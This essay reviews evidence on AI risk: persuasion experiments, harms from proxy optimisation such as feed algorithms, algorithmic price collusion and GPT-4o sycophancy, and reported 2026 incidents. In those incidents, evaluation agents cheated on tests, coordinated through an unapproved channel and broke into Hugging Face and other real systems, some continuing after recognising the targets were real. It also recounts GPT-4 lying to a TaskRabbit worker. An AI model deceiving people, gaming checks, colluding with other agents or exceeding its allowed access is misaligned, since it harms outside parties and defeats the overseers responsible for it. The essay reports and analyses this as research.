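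Forty-three of the debaters then used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. After eight hours of coaching, they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p.

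These results justify calling AI superhuman at persuading strangers in short text chats, at least compared with the experts tested. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better, and so might a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the experts couldn't use prepared text.

### Why long, factual messages work

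The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. To test the effect of these differences, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write messages of roughly human length at human speed. Factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

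The AI systems therefore seem to have won because of how much information they supplied. There was no sign that they understood their listeners better than the debaters did. This supports premise 3, because it removes one reason for thinking that persuasion requires a deep understanding of people. But a system that persuades with facts needs broad knowledge, because it has to know facts about whatever subject comes up.

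An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in Britain, with the models instructed to use one of several strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies based on moral values or sympathetic listening had smaller effects than either. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

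The emphasis on facts made the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in a short chat runs out of accurate ones. Rand told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so falsehoods did not seem to be what persuaded people.

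Listeners in the 2026 experiments with debaters were poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Someone who doesn't care about the truth can therefore use the most persuasive settings without making listeners much more suspicious.

Training after the initial stage also affects persuasiveness more than size does. OpenAI trained two versions of GPT-4o differently after that stage, and their persuasiveness differed by about 3.5 points, though they were probably equally large. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add about 1.6 points.

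Personal data seems to matter less than Salvi and colleagues' debates suggested. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, adapting the arguments to the individual added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages adapted to the recipient were not clearly better than a generic message. The 707-issue study is larger and deserves more weight than Salvi and colleagues' debates, but the results may not conflict. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't win by presenting many facts, and knowing something about the listener may have mattered more.

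### Whether a small model is enough

The 2025 study appears to show that a small model with special training can persuade as well as a much larger general one. If so, persuasion would look more like chess, a skill that a system can have without many others. The small model, Llama 3.1 8B, has eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and is small enough to run on a laptop. Its persuasive effect was about 6 points before any work to make it more persuasive and about 9 afterwards, as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

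But the small model had help from a second model. For each reply, the small model wrote at least 12 drafts, and the second model chose the one most likely to change the listener's mind. The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations, so the combined system included a model related to the large one it was supposed to match. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models directly on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This could have made the small model more persuasive on its own, but it produced no reliable gain.

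Newer evidence is weak. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, showed 835 people written arguments on ten political issues. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small amount. GPT-4's arguments did no better than a neutral text. Other studies found very different results, so this experiment may have missed most of what makes a chatbot persuasive. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also made small models more persuasive, by rewarding them for success in test environments built from records of people persuading each other. Neither result shows that a small model can match the best general models in live conversation.

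The evidence that a model can persuade people with modest capabilities is stronger when it only has to write a single message. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) found that larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but that the gains shrank quickly with size. Greater coherence and staying on topic could entirely explain the larger models' advantage, so making a model bigger adds little once it can do both.

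Even a small language model is a broad system. Llama 3.1 8B can discuss hundreds of political issues, translate a letter and write simple programs, although it does many of these things badly. Nobody has shown that a system can persuade people in conversation but do almost nothing else, in the way that Stockfish can only play chess. The experiments support premise 3 for broad systems. GPT-4, which few people would call AGI, could match human debaters in tests of short arguments like those from 2023, and GPT-4o was among the systems that competed against the debate champions.

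### Opinions and actions

An AI system that works through people needs them to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI system made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign.

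Conversations' effects on opinions and on signatures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the techniques had the largest effect on signatures, at 23.7 points.

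AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it prompted action mostly among existing supporters. An AI agent that needed an accomplice might therefore do better to look for someone already willing than to convert someone who wasn't. That would make the task easier, since the agent could find willing people largely by asking enough people.

These actions required little sacrifice from the participants, however. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donations came out of a bonus that the researchers had just given them. The two experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI system could persuade somebody to empty a bank account or break the law.

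### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from their chat experiments with debaters and canvassers. Of these, 2,782 rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

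Some of AI's persuasive effect remains after a month. In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, and about a third remained among the American voters, according to News Central TV.

How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A swindler needs the victim to believe the story only until the money arrives, and a campaign can talk to voters the day before an election. Someone trying to change what a whole society believes would need to keep reaching the same people. Repeated conversations might make the effects last, but Claude's influence declined in the quiz experiment, which gives some reason to doubt that.

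### The difficulty of reaching people

Researchers pay participants to read what a chatbot writes, but outside an experiment most people would close the chat window. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this difference matters.

In their survey experiments, with 10,417 participants, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. This probably understates how persuasive current systems can be. The chatbots used older Claude models, and the researchers had told them to build rapport in simple language. The chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the AI systems in the debaters' experiment wrote in one message.

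Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's social networks, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations. Assuming each conversation raised support by a lasting 5 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,300 people reached.

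Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison favors the chatbot because it assumes that the chatbot keeps its full experimental effect in the real world, while a video keeps only 1%, the lowest guess among 12 experts. The median guess for video was 14%, which would lower its cost to about $7 per vote.

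Reaching people is much easier for anyone who controls a chatbot they already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and they may return to the same one for years. The company that runs a chatbot could influence these users without advertising to attract them, and so could the chatbot itself if that served its goals. A chatbot may also affect users without trying to persuade them, as sycophantic chatbots do when they flatter people.

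### Whether a slight advantage is enough

People who worry about AI persuasion often reply that it doesn't have to work like hypnosis, because elections, contracts and court cases go to whoever is more persuasive. A slight advantage might be enough to win most of them.

The evidence that AI systems persuade people well is least convincing for situations where someone is arguing for the other side. In the main experiments, the persuader had the listener's full attention and nobody argued against it. In an election, both parties can use the same AI systems, which may cancel out much of the advantage. Opponents can also try to discredit the AI system. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Telling people that they are talking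 to an AI probably gives little protection, since Chen and colleagues' chatbots were equally persuasive whether they claimed to be humans or AI systems.

A slight advantage also helps little when a system must persuade particular people. If it needs the agreement of five officials who decide independently, and has a 60% chance with each, it will persuade all five about 8% of the time. Raising the chance with each to 70% would be a considerable improvement in persuasive skill, but the plan would still fail about five times out of six.

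Fraud, by contrast, doesn't require an AI system to be more persuasive than people, because the fraudster can choose the targets and usually has no rival in the conversation. Human fraudsters have to divide their time among their victims, so a program that persuaded no better than an ordinary con artist would be dangerous if it could hold a million conversations at once. The claim that slight superiority is enough therefore understates the danger from fraud, though it overstates the danger to a well-defended institution.

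### Persuading for a purpose of its own

In all of these persuasion experiments, people told the AI system what to argue for. The results are direct evidence for the tool conclusion, since a political party or a criminal could give the same instruction. They are only partial evidence for premise 3 in an argument about systems that pursue goals, because such a system would also have to notice that a person could help or hinder it, decide whom to approach, and work out what that person needed to believe.

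In a well-known example from early 2023, researchers from the group now called METR tested GPT-4 before its release. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

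GPT-4 had a lot of help in this test, according to later accounts, though many people retold it as a machine hiring and deceiving a human by itself. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions. The researchers also suggested TaskRabbit and prompted GPT-4 to write out its reasoning. However, GPT-4 seems to have produced the excuse about its eyesight without help.

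The case shows that a system well short of AGI could produce a suitable lie when a person's question got in the way of its task. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could have planned the operation, and fooling a worker who had little reason to care about the answer takes little persuasive skill. Later agents, including one that pressured a software maintainer, have acted with less help.

### Mass propaganda and the manipulation of powerful people

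Richard Ngo distinguishes two dangers. One is AI propaganda, in which a campaign or government uses moderately persuasive systems on a large population. The other is "mind-hacking", his term for using much stronger methods on selected people, such as politicians.

Ngo thinks a narrow AI might be good at manipulation. Developers could collect plenty of data because many people can give detailed feedback, and the data would stay useful because human psychology changes slowly. Manipulating one person also depends little on the rest of the world. This is the best available argument for the strong form of premise 3, which the conclusion about narrow systems depends on.

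The experiments give Ngo's argument limited support. Researchers collected tens of thousands of conversations and trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds. But using that model to choose replies added only about 0.6 points to the persuasiveness of the leading commercial models, so a large amount of feedback has not yet uncovered a general weakness in human psychology. Ngo's second point also applies better to survey participants than to ministers. A minister's decisions depend on advisers, party colleagues and events, and a system trying to influence those decisions would have to understand all of these without being able to practise on thousands of ministers.

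Ngo expects powerful people to be the main targets of mind-hacking, which would give them strong reason to ban it quickly. A system that attempted it would also have to behave in unusual ways that monitoring software might detect. He expects propaganda to be weaker but harder to restrict, and its targets to be less well informed. He thinks propaganda's main effect would be to make a totalitarian takeover more likely.

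Nearly all the experimental evidence comes from single short conversations with ordinary members of the public, which resemble propaganda. Hardly any experiments test the patient manipulation of one important person. For a system with its own goals, that person could be a politician or, as Hackenburg and colleagues mention, someone whose job is to check AI systems for problems. People who do that job already read what the system writes, so it wouldn't have to find a way to reach them.

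In *Persuasion Tools*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) considered a future in which people use AI to produce the most convincing case for any conclusion they like. He expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too, so that society would become worse, but not massively worse, at working out what is true. This is milder than the takeover raised in the post's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?". Persuasion tools also serve the goals of the people who use them, so the future he described is not a takeover by AI.

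His forecast underestimated the technology, which went from roughly matching ordinary people at persuasion to beating debate champions within a few years. The forecast may still be right about the effect on society, because AI's persuasive skill has grown much faster than anyone's ability to get the public to listen.

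## Harm from systems that optimise a single measure

Premise 4 is that a goal-pursuing system skilled at planning and persuasion could cause large harm, but some harm requires neither skill. Companies have long run programs that optimise a single score, such as clicks or profit, and some of these programs have hurt people without anyone intending it. Most of them are far from AGI by any definition, which shows that a system can do damage with a target and few other abilities.

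### What a score leaves out

Suppose a program has to choose which of two posts to show in a social-media feed. The numbers below are invented, and each row gives the results for one post when 1,000 people see it.

| Post | Clicks | People who end up angrier at their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new bus route | 50 | 1 |
| False rumour about the next town | 60 | 20 |

A program that scores posts only by clicks will show the rumour, because the 19 extra people angered by the rumour don't affect its score. If the company subtracted w clicks for each angry person, the bus report would score 50 − w and the rumour 60 − 20w, so the program would show the bus report for any w above 10/19, or about half a click. This is harder to do in practice because software counts clicks automatically, whereas somebody has to ask people whether they are angry.

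Clicks are a proxy, a measure that stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether people value what they read. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the term "proxy gaming" for AI systems that optimise a flawed objective to an extreme degree. The agent that put a bucket over its head instead of watering tomatoes is an example. The problem gets worse when a system has more options. A program that chooses between two posts can do limited damage, but one that chooses among ten million will find the few with the most clicks, and those are the most likely to have been clicked for reasons other than their value to the reader.

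### Russell's claim about social media

Stuart Russell thinks systems that optimise a single measure are already causing harm on a huge scale. In a Guardian interview, *'Yeah, we're spooked'* (Davis, 2021), he expressed concern that a machine need not be more intelligent than humans in everything to pose a serious risk. His example was the algorithms that choose what people read and watch.

He also said on a World Economic Forum podcast that the way to get the most clicks is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", somebody who will click more readily on whatever comes next. The algorithm can do this without understanding people or even knowing that they exist. It treats each person as a record of perhaps the last 1,000 items and whether they clicked on each one, and it learns which next item leads to the most clicks in the long run.

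The period over which a program maximises clicks can determine what it shows a user. Imagine a user who clicks on five items a day when her feed is varied. If the feed showed only angry political posts, she would click on four a day for the first ten days, then eight a day once she was following the subject closely. A program that maximises clicks over one day keeps the feed varied, because five is more than four. A program that maximises clicks over 30 days switches her to the angry posts, because they bring 200 clicks (40 + 160) instead of 150.

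Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, demonstrated this incentive with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A program trained to maximise long-run engagement pushed the users' preferences towards the same point, and a program that considered only immediate engagement did so to a lesser degree. The experiment assumed a model of how preferences shift, so its results apply to real people only if their preferences shift in that way. The paper noted that nobody had measured how much real recommenders change users' preferences. Russell called the real-world evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies keep the data to themselves.

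There is good reason to doubt that recommendation algorithms often learn to change what users want in order to make them more predictable. Changing what somebody wants is slow and uncertain, and the reward for it is probably tiny compared with the reward for showing them something they would click on today. Extreme posts get clicks today, so an algorithm might promote them even if they had no effect on what anyone wanted afterwards, and the feed would look much the same to an outsider. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need the companies' data to test whether training still favours extreme posts when those posts don't make users more predictable.

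### What happened when researchers changed the feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they compared the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm ranked highest with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's picks were more emotional and more hostile to the other political side. Users said that the political tweets the algorithm picked made them feel worse about that side, and they didn't prefer those tweets to the political ones in the other set.

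The feed may not change anyone for long. In 2020, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported that these users spent much less time on the platforms but were no less polarised after three months. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) also found no effect on polarisation when Facebook showed people less content from sources that shared their politics.

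These results seemed to count against Russell's claim, but an experiment that switched an algorithm on was more favourable to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The table shows the change, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their existing feed.

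| Opinion | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people who later switched it off kept following those accounts. A study that only switches an algorithm off, as the Meta study did, would miss such an effect. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

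The opinions moved to the right, and dislike of the other party didn't change. This fits better with an algorithm that happens to favour conservative posts than with one that makes people extreme because extreme people are predictable. Gauthier and colleagues also note that results like these depend on what a platform's owner prefers, so clicks may not be the only cause.

Two experiments did change how people felt about the other party, but they used rankings designed by researchers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. After a week, those who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.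 Both estimates have wide margins that nearly reach zero. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, which is awkward for the idea that chasing clicks selects for hostility. (Political posts as a whole did get more engagement than other posts.)

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. That is equivalent to reversing roughly two and a half years of growth in the United States, where the gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or on support for political violence. People spent slightly less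 time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

The posts a feed shows can therefore modestly change political opinions. None of these experiments tests Russell's more striking claim, that algorithms choose posts because the posts will make users predictable. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and a shift of a degree or two is very weak support for that. The experiments could understate the effect, though, because each changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention, a change that no experiment on individual users could detect.

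### The flash crash

Automated trading caused sudden harm on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of American shares. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

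Under this rule, if traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. The rule relies on high volume meaning that there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders rush to resell what they have just bought. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster as the market fell.

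The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest point that day, and shares briefly lost around $1 trillion in value. Some companies' shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about 20 minutes. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% above or below their earlier level, so an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back. The lasting losses were a small fraction of the trillion dollars.

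People still disagree about the cause. The Chicago exchange objected that the fund's sales were a small part of the day's trading, and that more than half of them happened while prices were recovering. Prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London and had placed large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but few economists think he could have caused the crash alone. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who had access to the trading records, concluded that the high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse.

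The fund's program followed a fixed rule and did not plan. The damage came from many such programs reacting to one another faster than anyone could intervene, and the intelligence of each program hardly matters for that kind of harm.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

A shop that wants to maximise profit can let a program set its prices. Profit is exactly what the owner wants, but it doesn't measure the effect on customers. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) tested whether such programs would learn to keep prices high together, as a cartel does, without being told to.

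They simulated a market with two firms. Each firm's program started out knowing nothing about the market, tried out prices from a list of 15, and kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each price, given what both firms had charged in the previous round. The programs could not communicate except through their prices. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

profit gain = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>)

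where π is the average profit the programs reached, π<sub>N</sub> is the profit under ordinary competition and π<sub>M</sub> is the profit if both firms acted as a single monopoly. If competition would earn a firm 100 and monopoly 150, a profit of 140 gives a gain of 40/50, or 80%. The gains in the experiment were typically between 70% and 90%. They were lower with more firms, at 64% for three and 56% for four.

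High prices alone might mean only that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, and over the next few rounds both gradually returned to the old level. The programs had learned to punish a rival for undercutting them, which is how human cartels hold together. In most countries competition law prohibits agreements between firms, and no such agreement existed here.

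Critics doubted that pricing programs would produce high prices outside a simulation, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn and the simulated market never changed while they learned. Some also argued that prices were high because the programs experimented too little. A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues is the best evidence from a real market. Where two stations competed, their margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer from changes in pricing which stations used the software.

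The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models. Sara Fish and colleagues (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 in a similar simulated market, where they reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. Agents told to concentrate on long-run profit charged more than agents whose instructions also mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and their written plans showed more concern about starting a price war. Neither set of instructions suggested working with the competitor. GPT-4 presumably needed so few rounds because its training text included a great deal about price wars. If so, its broad training made it better at causing a harm that narrower programs had found by trial and error.

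### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. Users posted examples of the chatbot praising bad business ideas and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's own explanation is consistent with optimising a proxy. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company concluded that this and other changes had weakened the reward that had limited flattery. People often like answers that agree with them. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial gave good results. The company had no test for sycophancy and released the update. In effect, it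 used users' approval both to train the model and to check the result, so the check could not reveal the problem.

OpenAI has acknowledged the flattery and its probable cause, but there is less evidence about harm to users. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in which people discussed real conflicts in their lives with chatbots. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, so a company that trains on ratings would reward the harmful version. The effect was mild, and the experiment didn't follow people over months.

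The most serious claims are allegations made in lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, and several other families later brought similar cases. The families allege that GPT-4o encouraged dependence and validated suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to sources of help. He died two weeks before the April update, so his case concerns GPT-4o's general behaviour rather than the few days of extreme flattery. Even with a record of what the model wrote, it is hard to establish what a person in distress would have done without it.

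### A drug-discovery model with a human goal

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a model for finding new medicines had proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent VX and new molecules that the model predicted to be more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them, and such predictions can be wrong. The result suggests that a narrow tool built for a good purpose could supply some of the expertise that a hostile group lacks.

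In their overview, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside write that the model generated these candidates "entirely on its own". It did the calculation on its own, but the researchers running it chose toxicity as the target because they wanted to find out how their technology could be misused. The model did what they asked, so the case supports only the conclusion about AI as a tool. With GPT-4o, OpenAI optimised for approval and got flattery it didn't want. A better measure might have prevented the flattery, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants to make poison, because toxicity is already the right measure for that purpose.

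### No plan beyond the score

Social-media feeds, trading programs, pricing programs and GPT-4o all affected people without being AGI, though GPT-4o is broad and the others are narrow. None of them acted to stop its operators from correcting it. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within about a day of deciding to, and a five-second trading pause halted the slide in the futures market. A shop can replace its pricing program overnight. The pricing programs came closest to resisting correction, since they punished rivals that cut prices, but they could only set prices.

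One would expect this from the conditions behind Omohundro's argument about off switches. A feed algorithm can only choose posts and a trading program can only place orders, and neither has a model of the people who could switch it off. GPT-4o could have written about its operators, but it flattered users because training had made agreeable answers more likely, and there is no sign that the flattery was part of a plan to win allies.

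A system that raises its score by pleasing users or enriching its owner gives them a reason to defend it, even if it never seeks their support. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. On the podcast, Russell made a similar point about social media companies, which have strong reasons to leave an algorithm alone when it earns them billions.

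### Whether scale is enough

A small effect on each person can add up to large harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. The figure doesn't measure how many were worse off for talking to a chatbot, and some may have been better off. But if flattery made things worse for one in a thousand of them, it would harm 1,200 people in a week, and no single conversation would show the scale of the harm.

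Small harms repeated many times don't as easily add up to a catastrophe, meaning civilisation-wide or irreversible harm. Harm that large is conspicuous, and people can switch off a system that doesn't resist, unless something prevents them from doing so in time. The damage could be too fast, as the flash crash would have been without the automatic pause. It could also be too hard to see, which is a real possibility with gradual changes in political opinion, or too profitable for anyone to want to stop it. Even a very simple program could cause a catastrophe if human institutions failed in one of these ways.

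The philosopher Adam Bales makes the best case for taking this seriously in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). He assumes that no AI system ever pursues a goal without limit, and argues that catastrophe could still happen if separate harms made one another worse. For example, disinformation might weaken trust in a government while automation made accidents rarer but larger, because one failure could now bring down a whole power network. A government that nobody trusted would then find it harder to deal with the blackout.

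Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, and his list of harms includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which people would supply the goal. He also assumes that AI will come to equal or exceed human performance at many more tasks. His argument therefore doesn't show that feeds and pricing programs could destroy a civilisation by themselves, though they could leave a society less able to cope with something worse.

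## Real incidents caused by AI agents pursuing assigned tasks

In 2026, AI agents that could plan broke into several organisations' computers while working on tasks that people had given them. These incidents test premise 4 more directly than the harm done by feeds and pricing programs, which don't plan, because the agents chose the harmful steps themselves. The best-documented cases all happened during tests of hacking skill. The testers had asked the agents to attack something, but not the people and companies they attacked.

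### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on a set of 898 hacking problems called ExploitGym. In each problem, an agent had to use a specific weakness in a piece of software to obtain a secret string, or "flag". Under the instructions, it would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

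Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the fullest account of what the agents were trying to achieve. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI let them study about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many of the problems were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on them found an unapproved way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 agents used it, mostly to look for ways to cheat.

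Within hours, the agents had worked out the correct flags. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program checked transcripts. OpenAI's version did not, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The attack followed from their goal together with this mistaken belief, so someone who knew only the goal and the real scoring rules would not have predicted it.

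OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Both motives were common. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, produced these counts. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check them carefully and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

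The agents were surprisingly organised. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and some recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing. One recruit promised to take part and then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already spoiled its own score and that the result would help hundreds of others. The recruit seems to have gone ahead.

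Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to join the attack. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). A more typical agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

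In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets for users. They also gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

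Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was happening. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, suddenly stopped running early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, after other agents' attacks on its own systems had set off an alarm. It had received a warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

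### Three breaches that went unnoticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models' task was to find a flag in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped to run the tests.

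| Model | Runs | Damage | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and got further into one company's infrastructure | Considered the possibility, but decided that it was in a simulation |
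| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's web application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

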